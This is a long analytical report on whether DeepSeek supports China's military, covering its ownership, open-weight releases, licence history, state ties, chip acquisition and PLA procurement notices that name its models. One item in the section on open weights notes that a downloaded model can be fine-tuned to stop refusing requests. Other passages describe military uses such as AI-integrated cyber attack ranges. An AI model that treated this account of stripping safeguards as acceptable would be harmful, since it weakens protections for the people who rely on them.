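# Does DeepSeek support China's military? The US allegation, the procurement record and the company's commercial profile

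## DeepSeek's owners, its public models and its ties to the Chinese state

DeepSeek is a company in Hangzhou, China, that develops large language models and publishes them for anyone to download. In June 2025 an unnamed US State Department official told Reuters that the company willingly supports China's military and intelligence operations in ways that go beyond making its models public. Chinese military bodies use the models, but whether the company helps them is disputed. The answer depends partly on who controls DeepSeek and what it gives away.

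### From hedge fund to AI company

Liang Wenfeng and two classmates from Zhejiang University founded High-Flyer in February 2016. It is a quantitative hedge fund, which means it trades using statistical models rather than stock-pickers' judgement. By 2021 all of its strategies used AI. This took a lot of computing power, so High-Flyer built its own computing clusters. The first, Fire-Flyer I, cost about 200 million yuan. The second cost about 1 billion yuan and had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which High-Flyer reportedly bought before the US restricted their sale to China in 2022. In April 2023 the fund announced a research body for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human capabilities), and in July it spun this off as DeepSeek.

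The known funding for the models that made DeepSeek famous came from High-Flyer, a private fund. Venture capital firms were reluctant to invest because they saw no quick way to sell their stakes, and DeepSeek took no outside investment until 2026.

The origin of its later chips is less clear. An April 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on China said that DeepSeek "reportedly" uses tens of thousands of chips now under export restrictions, according to the summary HSToday published. DeepSeek seems to be moving towards Chinese hardware. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that the company planned a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 160,000 Huawei Ascend chips.

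DeepSeek's chatbot is free. The company charges developers for access to models on its own servers through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. For years it showed little interest in selling anything else, but that is changing. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) reports that the company hired its first chief financial officer in September 2026. It also cites market talk that DeepSeek has engaged the brokerage Citic Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, with a prospectus due by the end of the year. The prospectus could be relevant to the US allegation because Chinese issuers normally have to disclose their largest customers, though they can seek exemptions for state secrets.

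### Who owns DeepSeek in late 2026

Liang personally controls DeepSeek, and a few dozen outside investors hold an economic share in it. Many accounts still list High-Flyer as the owner, which is out of date.

DeepSeek's first outside funding round closed in June 2026. The largest backer was Liang, who put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Observers had expected the Big Fund, a state chip-investment vehicle, to lead the round. A second, much larger round followed in the autumn. DeepSeek has disclosed no details of it, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, so the investors' names come from registration records and the sums mostly from people close to the deal.

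| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | about 51 billion yuan | about 105.5 billion yuan |
| Valuation afterwards | about 400 billion yuan | about 615.5 billion yuan |
| Tencent (internet) | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| CATL (batteries) | 5 billion | 10 billion |
| National AI fund (state) | about 1 billion | 1 billion |
| State investors' share of the money | 2% | 27% |

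The last row comes from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, and 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) relays its figures in Chinese. The state-backed names include the telecoms operators China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life, and the financial firms CICC and Citic Securities.

The 27% is the state's share of the money raised in one funding round, not its stake in DeepSeek. On these figures, state investors put in about 28.5 billion yuan, which buys roughly 4.6% of a company worth 615.5 billion yuan. Including the small first-round stake, they hold about 5%.

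Most of that money came without voting rights. The second-round investors put their funds into a partnership that holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Liang owns 99% of the company that runs the partnership, and puts his combined direct and indirect stake in DeepSeek at about 67.42%. In the first round, only the national AI fund invested outside Liang's partnership, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). It may have done so again in the second round. DeepSeek's registered capital rose in November by slightly more than the new partnership's holding. The difference, about 0.16% of the company, is worth roughly 1 billion yuan at the new valuation, which matches the fund's reported investment, though linking the two is only an inference from the filings.

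Liang also seems to have dictated terms. According to sources cited in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026), DeepSeek vetted the investors, shared little information with them and left almost no room for negotiation. One state-backed investor stayed out because its rules did not let it invest through such a structure. This does not look like a state takeover. A 5% holding with hardly any votes gives little influence over a company, and the Chinese state has more effective means of influence that do not depend on shares.

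The Pentagon added Tencent and CATL, both private investors in DeepSeek, to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. Both called the listing a mistake. The listing is a US judgement about two shareholders and does not show what DeepSeek sells or to whom.

### What publishing the weights lets a stranger do

A trained language model is, physically, a very large set of numbers known as weights. They determine what text the model produces in response to a prompt. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access. DeepSeek publishes its weights, which makes its models "open-weight", and a stranger can then do the following:

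1. Download the files from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, or from anyone who already has a copy. At least one user there has re-uploaded DeepSeek's R1 model under a different account.
2. Install free software that runs the model. The page for V4-Pro, DeepSeek's large 2026 model, comes with the commands to type, and the result is a server that answers questions on the user's own machine.
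3. Disconnect that machine from the internet. The model still works, which is just what a military network needs.
4. Train the model further on private documents, a step known as fine-tuning, or train it to stop refusing certain requests.
5. Rename the result, build it into a product and pass it on.

The main obstacle to running DeepSeek's models is hardware. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and needs a server full of high-end chips. But DeepSeek has released much smaller models, including versions of R1 with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, that an ordinary office could run on one well-equipped machine.

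Users can run DeepSeek's public models without an account with the company. The weights are data and contain no program that could report back to DeepSeek, and the user chooses the software that runs them. Hugging Face may have a record of a download, but not of a copy handed over on a hard drive. DeepSeek also cannot recall a file that thousands of people already have. In a November 2026 report on American companies' use of Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee similarly complain that a model can change its name and move from product to product, and is far harder to trace than a piece of equipment.

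With paid API access, by contrast, each request passes through DeepSeek's own servers, so the company can log it, bill for it and cut the customer off. But other firms can run the same kind of service with the same weights. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) offers one such model to NVIDIA's customers, with a notice that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed it. An online service with "DeepSeek" in its name may therefore have no connection to the company.

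### The licence that barred military use

Under the licence that DeepSeek (2023) issued for its early models on 23 October 2023, users agreed not to use a model or anything derived from it "For military use in any way". The licence made no exception for hospitals, logistics or training. Anyone who passed on a model, modified or not, had to impose the same restriction on the next user. DeepSeek also reserved the right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise", and disputes were to go to the courts of its home city under Chinese law.

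When DeepSeek released V3, its flagship, on 26 December 2024, it still attached a separate model licence that barred military use (DeepSeek, 2024). It dropped that bar on 20 January 2025, when it released R1 under the MIT License, a standard software licence that permits anyone to deal in the software "without restriction", provided they keep the copyright notice. The company's major language models since then, V3.1, V3.2, V4 and V4.1, have all carried the MIT License too. Under DeepSeek's documentation for V4, the MIT License covers the downloaded weights, while the company's terms of service govern the API.

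It would be a stretch to treat the licence change as a decision to serve the military. DeepSeek presented it as a benefit to developers, who could now commercialise the model and train others on its output, and did not mention the armed forces. The MIT License is a very common choice for open software, and adopting it removed every use restriction, including those on harming children and spreading falsehoods.

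The change means that a military unit running R1 or V4 breaches no licence, so DeepSeek has no contractual ground for objecting, while a unit running the original V3 is in breach, at least on paper. It is doubtful that the old rule would ever have stopped anyone. Meta's licence for its Llama models also barred military use, but Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Llama anyway. DeepSeek also could not have enforced the remote restriction in its 2023 licence, because it has no technical means of reaching a model on someone else's machine.

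### Ties to the state

Liang attended a symposium held by Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. On 17 February he was among the private entrepreneurs who met President Xi Jinping in Beijing, along with the heads of Tencent, BYD and Xiaomi. The invitations are good evidence that China's leaders value DeepSeek, but they do little to show that it performs any service for the state.

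The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that High-Flyer was holding their passports. If the report is right, someone considered those employees' knowledge sensitive. But a company might impose the same restrictions to avoid losing trade secrets and staff to foreign rivals, so the restrictions alone do not indicate military work.

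The House Select Committee went further in its April 2025 report, citing corporate filings to allege "significant" ties to Chinese government interests (Claims Journal, 2025). It described DeepSeek and High-Flyer as parts of an "integrated ecosystem" connected to state-linked hardware distributors and to Zhejiang Lab, a research institute. The report also places DeepSeek in the Hangzhou Chengxi Science and Technology Innovation Corridor, a state-sponsored project to build a Chinese Silicon Valley, according to CyberScoop. If the filings bear them out, these connections are real but rather ordinary, because a Hangzhou technology company that buys a lot of hardware would find it hard to avoid state-linked neighbours and suppliers.

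Chinese law would leave DeepSeek little room to refuse if the police or a state security agency wanted a user's records. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, in force since 2017, requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies, and the Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when those agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations.

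But the same duties apply to every Chinese company, including many that nobody accuses of anything. The laws let the state demand help, but they don't show whether it has done so. They also make any denial less credible, because a company that had helped an intelligence agency would have to keep that secret. And they concern intelligence and policing, which are quite different from supplying software to an army.

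Military-civil fusion comes closer to that. It is the state policy of making civilian technology and firms serve military needs, and of transferring military technology to civilian use. Xi made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s, and in 2017 the Communist Party set up a central commission under him to direct it. In practice it means opening military procurement to private companies, sharing laboratories and backing technologies with both civilian and military uses. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that Beijing increasingly relies on civilian AI firms for military applications (FDD 2026).

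If that is right, it would be unsurprising if DeepSeek supplied the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. It is reasonable to give the US official's claim higher starting odds than a similar claim about, say, a Danish company. But the policy covers the whole economy, so evidence about the firm itself is needed to tell whether it has signed a military contract or merely published something the military found useful.

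### Four possible connections

What would count as evidence depends on the kind of connection. There are four, and the examples here are invented.

*Independent use* means that a military body downloads the public models and runs them without the company's involvement. Suppose the computer department of an army hospital installs V4 on its own server to summarise patients' notes. Evidence of this might include a tender for servers that mentions the model, or a journal article by the hospital's engineers. DeepSeek would have no contract or invoice, and quite possibly would not know about the installation.

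In *contractor integration*, another firm does the work and is paid for it. For example, a software company in Nanjing might fine-tune R1 to read maps and sell the product to a brigade. The sale would probably produce a procurement notice (a published request or award) listing the software company as the winner, and perhaps a brochure advertising that the product uses DeepSeek. These documents would implicate DeepSeek only if the contractor had also bought help from it, but they are easy to mistake for proof because DeepSeek's name is on them.

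*Direct support* means that DeepSeek itself gives a military or intelligence body services, engineering help, special access or a tailored model. For example, its engineers might spend a month at a PLA institute adapting an unreleased model. Good evidence would be a contract award naming DeepSeek or an affiliate as supplier, a payment, a jointly written paper or testimony from a witness. A secret contract might leave no public record, so finding no evidence counts against direct support but doesn't rule it out.

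*Data sharing* means that DeepSeek gives users' data to the Chinese state, for example by handing over an Ohio engineer's chat history when a state security officer asks for it. It does not involve military use of the models. Proof would have to come from the request itself, the company's internal logs, an intercepted message or a former employee. Outsiders can show from the app's network traffic that users' data reach servers in China, but not who reads the data afterwards.

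## What a US official alleged in June 2025

Reuters published its interview with the senior State Department official on 23 June 2025. The story, which NDTV reprinted in full as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, contains six claims.

| The official's claim | Kind of connection | Evidence in the story | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek willingly supports military and intelligence operations | Direct support | None | What the support is, who gets it, since when |
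| It has provided technology services to PLA research institutions | Direct support | None | Which services, which institutions |
| Procurement records of the PLA and the wider defence industry mention it more than 150 times | Could be any kind of military use | A count, which Reuters could not verify | What the records show DeepSeek doing, if anything |
| It shares user information and statistics with Beijing's surveillance apparatus | Data sharing | None | Which agency, whose data |
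| It has access to "large volumes" of Nvidia's H100 chips | None | Three other sources say it has some | How many, and whether it owns or rents them |
| It sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls | None | None | Which companies, and whether it worked |

### Support for the military

The official said that DeepSeek's effort "goes above and beyond open-source access" to its models. So the official knew of the innocent explanation, that the PLA had simply downloaded publicly available models, and rejected it, which makes the claim harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding. But "support" could mean anything from a team of engineers working inside a PLA institute for a year to an hour of telephone advice to an army hospital.

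The claim about technology services is slightly more specific because it identifies a type of recipient, but it could describe quite different things. If a PLA institute opened an ordinary paid account and sent its questions to DeepSeek's servers, DeepSeek would be providing it with a technology service, perhaps without knowing who the customer was. That would be direct support, but far less involved than building the institute its own model. The official's word "willingly" suggests something more deliberate.

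The 150 mentions are limited evidence that DeepSeek supports China's military, because a tender or a contractor's product can name DeepSeek without the company's involvement. The count also combines the PLA with other organisations in the defence industry. The official did not cite any award naming DeepSeek as the supplier.

*The Select* (2025), a weekly newsletter from the House Select Committee on China, had made a similar allegation two months earlier, in April 2025. It said that DeepSeek's tools had helped Chinese military research institutes generate code, write in foreign languages and develop models with possible uses in cyber warfare. The committee had just published a long report on DeepSeek that does not include this allegation. The newsletter and the official may have drawn on the same government information, in which case they count as one source. The newsletter's wording is also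 consistent with the institutes downloading the models and doing the work themselves.

### User data and the China Mobile link

According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the law requires companies to hand over data on request. The official said that DeepSeek is already sharing this data. The best-known public evidence on this point concerns China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator that the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military.

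Feroot Security, a Canadian cybersecurity company, deciphered a heavily disguised script on the login page of DeepSeek's website and found links to China Mobile's systems for checking users' identities. The Associated Press then asked two academics, Joel Reardon and Serge Egelman, to check the finding, and both confirmed that the code was there (Tau, 2025, *DeepSeek could send sensitive user information to Chinese state-owned telecoms company*). But neither they nor Feroot saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America. Reardon thought the code probably switches on for some users or ways of logging in. The researchers did not examine the phone app.

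Feroot's chief executive found it hard to believe that the code was an accident. It was probably deliberate, but it could have a routine purpose. Chinese websites often let people log in with a phone number, which the phone company confirms. That would explain why the link leads to an identity-checking system and why testers in North America did not trigger it.

The House Select Committee on China built on this work in its report of 16 April 2025, *DeepSeek Unmasked*. Its first finding is that DeepSeek "funnels Americans' data to the PRC through backend infrastructure" connected to a designated Chinese military company. The committee later concedes that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed". Its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), omits this caveat and describes DeepSeek as "covertly" sending the data to the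 Chinese Communist Party. But DeepSeek discloses in its privacy policy that it sends data to servers in China, and this is not the same as sending it to the Party.

The committee also objected to tracking tools from ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent in DeepSeek's products, and to the app sending much of its data without proper encryption. These are good reasons to keep secrets out of the app, but weak evidence that DeepSeek shares data deliberately, because poor encryption exposes users to any eavesdropper, including American ones.

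In the summer of 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. He wrote that using the models "may result in the transfer of sensitive data" to the Chinese government (Johnson, 2026, *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*). Mullin's on-the-record claim is weaker than the anonymous official's but doesn't contradict it, since a risk is enough to justify a ban.

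### The chips

The H100 is a powerful Nvidia chip for training and running AI models, and the US has restricted its export to China since 2022. Nvidia designed a weaker chip for the Chinese market, the H800, and sold it there until the US restricted the H800 too in 2023.

Reuters had other sources for only this part of the interview. Three people told the agency that DeepSeek had H100s acquired after the ban, though far fewer than the 50,000 claimed by the head of another AI company. Nvidia disagreed, saying its review indicated that DeepSeek "used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100".

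The official said that DeepSeek had "access to" H100s and had "sought to" use shell companies, but would not say whether it had managed to evade the controls. The official also said that DeepSeek was trying to access American chips remotely through data centres in Southeast Asia. Renting time on chips abroad was generally legal for a Chinese company unless it was on a US trade blacklist, which DeepSeek was not, or the exporter knew that the work would help develop weapons of mass destruction.

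The House committee's figures come from the analytics firm SemiAnalysis, which estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 60,000 Nvidia chips:

- 30,000 H20s, another chip made for China. The committee was still asking the government to restrict these, so DeepSeek could have bought them lawfully.
- 10,000 A100s, the number that High-Flyer reportedly bought before the 2022 restrictions.
- 10,000 H800s, which were legal to buy until 2023.
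- 10,000 H100s, which are the difficult ones to explain.

The committee writes that DeepSeek reportedly uses "tens of thousands" of restricted chips, but about two-thirds of those could be lawful purchases from before the rules changed. The committee is similarly imprecise about a Singapore case, saying that the authorities there charged three people in connection with illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Reuters reported that the charge was fraud and that the link to DeepSeek came from local media.

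In a December 2025 letter opposing chip sales to China, the committee's chairman, Moolenaar (2025), cited a story by The Information that DeepSeek was using banned Nvidia chips for a model. On balance, it seems likely that DeepSeek has had some H100s, but nobody has publicly established how many.

If all the chip claims are true, DeepSeek broke American export rules, or tried to, in order to get better hardware. Any AI company in China had that motive, with or without military ties. How a company got its chips does not show who its customers are. The two subjects get confused because the US justifies its chip controls partly on military grounds, which makes a smuggling allegation sound like a military one. The chip claims would point to a military link if a PLA front company had bought the chips for DeepSeek, or if DeepSeek had lent its cluster to a weapons institute, but the official alleged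 neither.

A company's willingness to set up shell companies makes it only slightly more likely that it is also hiding a military contract.

### Nvidia's help to DeepSeek

The committee also obtained Nvidia's internal records on DeepSeek, covering 2024. Representative John Moolenaar described them in a letter that the House Select Committee on China (2026) sent to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 28 January 2026. Nvidia staff had helped DeepSeek to train its models more efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", which means fitting the model, software and chips to one another to waste less computing time. Nvidia's records put the full training of the V3 model at 2.788 million H800 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour), the same figure DeepSeek had published. Moolenaar complained that Nvidia had helped a Chinese company get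 near-frontier results out of chips that Washington considered second-rate.

The letter offers good evidence that Nvidia helped DeepSeek but much weaker evidence that DeepSeek helped the PLA. Moolenaar concedes that nothing in the public record "flagged [DeepSeek] as a military contractor" when Nvidia helped it. For later events, he relies on two Washington think tanks, the Jamestown Foundation and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which had collected procurement records and media reports of PLA bodies, including military hospitals, using DeepSeek's models. Moolenaar's phrase "the type of access the PLA gained from DeepSeek" implies that the company granted this access, but the records and reports are only evidence that the PLA used the models.

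The accompanying press release, House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), describes Nvidia products that DeepSeek used and the PLA "then procured", but the letter documents the PLA's adoption of DeepSeek's models, not any purchase of Nvidia chips.

Moolenaar argues more broadly that military-civil fusion makes it impossible to tell commercial and military entities apart in China. This may be a sensible basis for export policy, the letter's real subject, but it applies to every Chinese company. The Trump administration had approved sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 to China that month, on condition that the chips did not go to entities assisting the military. Moolenaar wanted that condition strictly enforced.

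Nvidia did not dispute the technical help in its reply, which Reuters reported and The Standard reprinted in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*. It said that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications" and that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. This does not address Moolenaar's point, which was about an AI model that Nvidia had helped to improve. It is also not very convincing, since an army with enough domestic chips might still want better foreign ones. Nvidia had told Reuters in June 2025 that it does not support parties that have violated US export controls. Its 2024 work with DeepSeek is consistent with that only if DeepSeek's chips were lawful, as Nvidia maintains.

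### How much weight to give the official

The official's testimony is some evidence for the allegation. A senior State Department official may see intercepted messages, bank transfers or informants' reports that the government could not publish without losing the source. If DeepSeek had a secret arrangement with a PLA institute, the public would first hear of it in roughly this way, through a confident statement with no documents. Reuters described the claims as the US government's assessment, so they probably weren't just one official's hunch.

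There are several reasons to be cautious about the allegation. The interview took place during a trade war, when American officials had an interest in making a leading Chinese technology company look dangerous. The official introduced the claim with "We understand that", which signals a judgement, and did not say how confident the government was in it. The official also did not name a contract, an institute or a date, so nobody outside government can check the central claim and DeepSeek could not rebut it in detail. The official said DeepSeek's support went beyond letting the military download its models, but the procurement count offered as evidence does not distinguish between the two. Either the government has other evidence that it has kept secret, or it inferred more from the procurement records than they support.

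In June 2026, Reuters still attributed the claim to the same unnamed official, in a story that Malay Mail reprinted as *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). The story also reports that an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to a trade blacklist in 2025, which shows that concern about the company went beyond one person. The government has not published its reasons, which could be about chips as easily as about the PLA.

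In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee alleged direct contact between the Chinese military and Zhipu, a DeepSeek rival. Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, and that the committees had "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the two. For DeepSeek, the article describes military purchasing notices but no comparable visits. The committees also prepared a classified annex to their report, so they may know more than they have published.

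## DeepSeek's models in Chinese military procurement and research

The official's figure of 150 mentions probably came from a public report. Six days before Reuters published the interview, *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, reported more than 150 references to DeepSeek in procurement documents of the PLA and China's defence industry. Both the number and the mix of buyers match the official's account. Neither the official nor Reuters named a source, so the link is an inference. If it is right, the 150 mentions are not secret intelligence, and any real grounds for alleging direct support must come from other evidence.

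Haver added that some of the references are to the same documents, so there are fewer than 150 documents. The official did not mention this. Haver did not claim that DeepSeek had supplied anything.

### Why the counts differ

The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025, draws on six months of notices from the PLA's procurement platform. The same month, Reuters published its own review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, which the Taipei Times reprinted. Reuters saw Jamestown's report before publication, so the two reviews are not fully independent.

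In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) selected examples from thousands of AI-related PLA documents. They promised a full study of the PLA's language-model purchases, but it was not among the newest reports on CSET's website in early October 2026. The House committees' report of 20 November 2026 is mainly about Chinese models in American companies' products and uses military notices as supporting examples (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

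| Review | Records | Period | Result for DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haver | PLA and defence-industry procurement documents | February to late May 2025 | Over 150 references, in fewer documents |
| Jamestown Foundation | The PLA's procurement platform | Six months of 2025 | Dozens of documents |
| Reuters, in the Taipei Times | Tenders from PLA bodies that Reuters saw | 2025, up to October | About a dozen tenders |
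| McFaul and Bresnick | Thousands of AI-related PLA documents | Three years to April 2026 | Examples, no count |
| House committees, in Prokerala | Selected military notices | From October 2024 | At least four notices, no total |

These results are compatible, because the reviewers counted different things. A PLA unit may publish its intention to buy, then a tender, a correction and an award. If each of those four documents named DeepSeek twice, one purchase would produce eight references, and 150 references would come from about 19 purchases. Nobody has published the real ratio. Haver also included the defence industry, while Reuters counted only tenders from PLA bodies and could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen.

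Later accounts have overstated some of the figures. According to Reuters, Jamestown's analyst reviewed several hundred tenders, but only dozens of documents called for DeepSeek. Sun (2026), in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push*, writes that Jamestown looked at hundreds of DeepSeek tenders.

It is fairer to compare the dozens of notices featuring DeepSeek with the PLA's other AI requests than with everything on the platform, which posts about 25,000 notices a day, most of them unrelated to AI. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests from 2023 and 2024, or about 2,250 every six months. If the PLA kept up that pace in 2025, DeepSeek featured in perhaps a few per cent of its AI requests.

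The PLA favoured DeepSeek over other language models in 2025. Reuters found only one tender that named Alibaba's Qwen, and Haver found far fewer references to Qwen and Zhipu's ChatGLM than to DeepSeek. The 2026 notices in the House report tend to list several companies' models, so DeepSeek's lead may have shrunk, though there are too few examples to establish a trend.

### Sixteen chips for a PLA laboratory

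In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen of Nvidia's export-restricted H100 chips. According to McFaul and Bresnick, it wanted them for "electromagnetic-characterization modeling and infrared-characterization modeling" with two language models, DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. Such modeling probably means predicting how objects look to radar and heat sensors, which is useful for hiding one's own aircraft and recognising an enemy's.

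The supplier would most likely be a hardware dealer with access to H100s. DeepSeek does not sell chips, and the laboratory could download both models for free.

"DeepSeek-70B" is almost certainly the 70-billion-parameter version of R1. DeepSeek made that version by further training Meta's Llama on answers from the full R1, so if the notice implicates DeepSeek in the laboratory's work, it also implicates Meta.

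The number of chips suggests that the laboratory meant to fine-tune the model on its own data, though it may simply have wanted to serve many users at once. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, so two H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, are just enough to run it. Retraining the whole model by the standard method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes, which would fit in the 1,280 gigabytes of sixteen H100s. The laboratory would not need DeepSeek's help to fine-tune the model.

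It is unclear whether anyone sold the laboratory the chips or whether the research went ahead. A procurement request is good evidence of what a unit wanted when it published it, and an award also names the winner, but neither shows that the product arrived or worked. Probasco and colleagues think many of the requests they read were for trials, because the budgets were small and the deadlines were often only three to six months away. They did not try to measure how much the PLA adopted.

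### One cyber range or two?

A military unit in Anhui Province advertised in March 2025 for a cyber range, a practice network on which personnel rehearse attacking and defending computer systems. The range had to "achieve intelligent integration with DeepSeek and other large models". McFaul and Bresnick report that the unit wanted capabilities including "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

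The House committees cite a cyber-range notice of 10 July that contains the same two phrases. Prokerala's article gives no year, but it was published in November 2026, so the notice is probably from that July. The different dates suggest two documents, but the shared wording could mean that the Anhui unit was trying again to buy the same system or that another unit had copied its specification. Without the buyer's name or a project number for the July notice, it is safer to assume one project than two.

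Either way, a contractor would probably build the range and connect a model to it. The phrase "and other large models" suggests that the unit wanted to be able to swap models. DeepSeek's engineers would be valuable if the unit wanted a model trained specially for hacking, but neither account of the notices mentions one.

According to the House Homeland Security Committee, public reports attribute breaches at several South Korean banks in autumn 2026 to an attacker who used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The committees did not identify any live PLA operation that used a DeepSeek model in this way.

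Other PLA requests that name DeepSeek cover a wide range of work:

- In August 2025, a system for translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison.
- Software to command a group of unmanned vehicles, and a model for use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems.
- In January 2026, servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen.
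- In May, four companies' models for writing software on an internal military network with no internet access.
- In July, DeepSeek or Qwen for drafting medical records and assisting with clinical decisions.

The May request involves a network with no internet access, where the company could not see or answer the military's queries, so the PLA was not asking for DeepSeek's ordinary paid service. DeepSeek could still send engineers to the site, but the published description does not call for them.

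### Who wins the contracts

Private firms won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek-based tools for the PLA, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The foundation's main example is Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, which is eligible for classified work and won one of the largest contracts.

100 Trust's defence contracts, worth tens of millions of yuan, are all for AI hardware, and it builds its machines mainly with Huawei processors. The deal Jamestown describes as a DeepSeek contract may therefore be mostly an order for servers that can run DeepSeek's models. Sun reports that in February 2026 the PLA banned 100 Trust from military procurement for a year for submitting false bidding materials. The ban is a reason to distrust contractors' claims about their products, including how much they rely on DeepSeek.

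TRS, a Beijing data company, is a clearer example of a contractor using DeepSeek's models. It sells a model that searches and analyses public information for intelligence purposes, and its 2024 annual report suggests that customers include "multiple defense departments" and two PLA universities. TRS based the underlying system on a DeepSeek model in April 2024, according to Haver, and added R1 in early 2025. She warns that companies selling such tools have an incentive to exaggerate.

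In 2024, DeepSeek's models still carried the licence that barred military use. If TRS supplied the PLA with a product built on one of those models, it either broke the licence or had separate permission. Permission would be evidence that DeepSeek cooperated, but there is no sign of it, and TRS could easily have ignored the licence.

These researchers describe no award that names DeepSeek or an affiliate as the supplier, and they would have had every reason to highlight one if they had found it. But they mostly searched for requests that mention DeepSeek rather than contracts it had won, and classified purchases would not appear in public records. A State Department spokesperson told Reuters in October 2025 that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military, but did not identify a contract.

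The closest thing to an exception is a footnote by Probasco and colleagues. They note that many PLA requests are open only to companies at least three years old, but that this can't apply to all of them because China "is requesting models from DeepSeek", a company founded in 2023. A unit can request DeepSeek's models from any supplier, so such a request doesn't imply that DeepSeek itself was a possible bidder, and Probasco and colleagues cite no bid or award. The three-year rule makes it less likely that DeepSeek was a supplier, since it would have shut the company out of many tenders until July 2026.

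### What military researchers think of the models

Chinese military researchers have written a lot about DeepSeek, much of it about possible future uses. One group at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology proposed using its models to combine radar, satellite and drone data for electronic warfare, so that commanders could respond faster to enemy signals. Another claimed that DeepSeek's design cuts the energy needed for training by about 40% compared with GPT-4-class models. That saving would matter more to DeepSeek than to an army, which can download the trained model.

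A paper on drone combat describes DeepSeek as about one-eighth the size of GPT-4 and concludes that it could run on small platforms such as drones. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size when it released the model, so the comparison is at best an estimate. The full versions of V3 and R1 need a server full of chips, which a small drone cannot carry.

Researchers at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy are much more sceptical. They consider R1 too large for small autonomous platforms in the field. They prefer V3 for that purpose, but warn that it reasons less deeply and sometimes gives dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Jamestown's summary wrongly describes V3 as more compact than R1. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and the two are the same size. This error doesn't affect the concern about targeting.

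Defence research institutes also found that response times fluctuated, that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and that the tests were too small to give statistical confidence. Other analysts fear leaks and tampering because parts of the software are open. These concerns suggest that people have tried the system but are not ready to rely on it.

Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters, in a report carried by the Taipei Times, said it could not verify this. The claimed speed is about 208 scenarios a second, which suggests that a conventional simulator did most of the computation while the language model set it up or summarised the results. The human baseline is also odd, because it gives planners about 17 seconds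 per scenario.

### How far the PLA has got

Most of the public evidence concerns proposals. For example, Beihang University filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to target small, slow aircraft, but a patent does not show that anyone has built the system.

There is also some evidence of actual use. A senior official at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research. The institute belongs to a state aircraft maker, not the PLA. Jamestown found that police forces were also piloting DeepSeek, mostly for drafting documents and other basic tasks.

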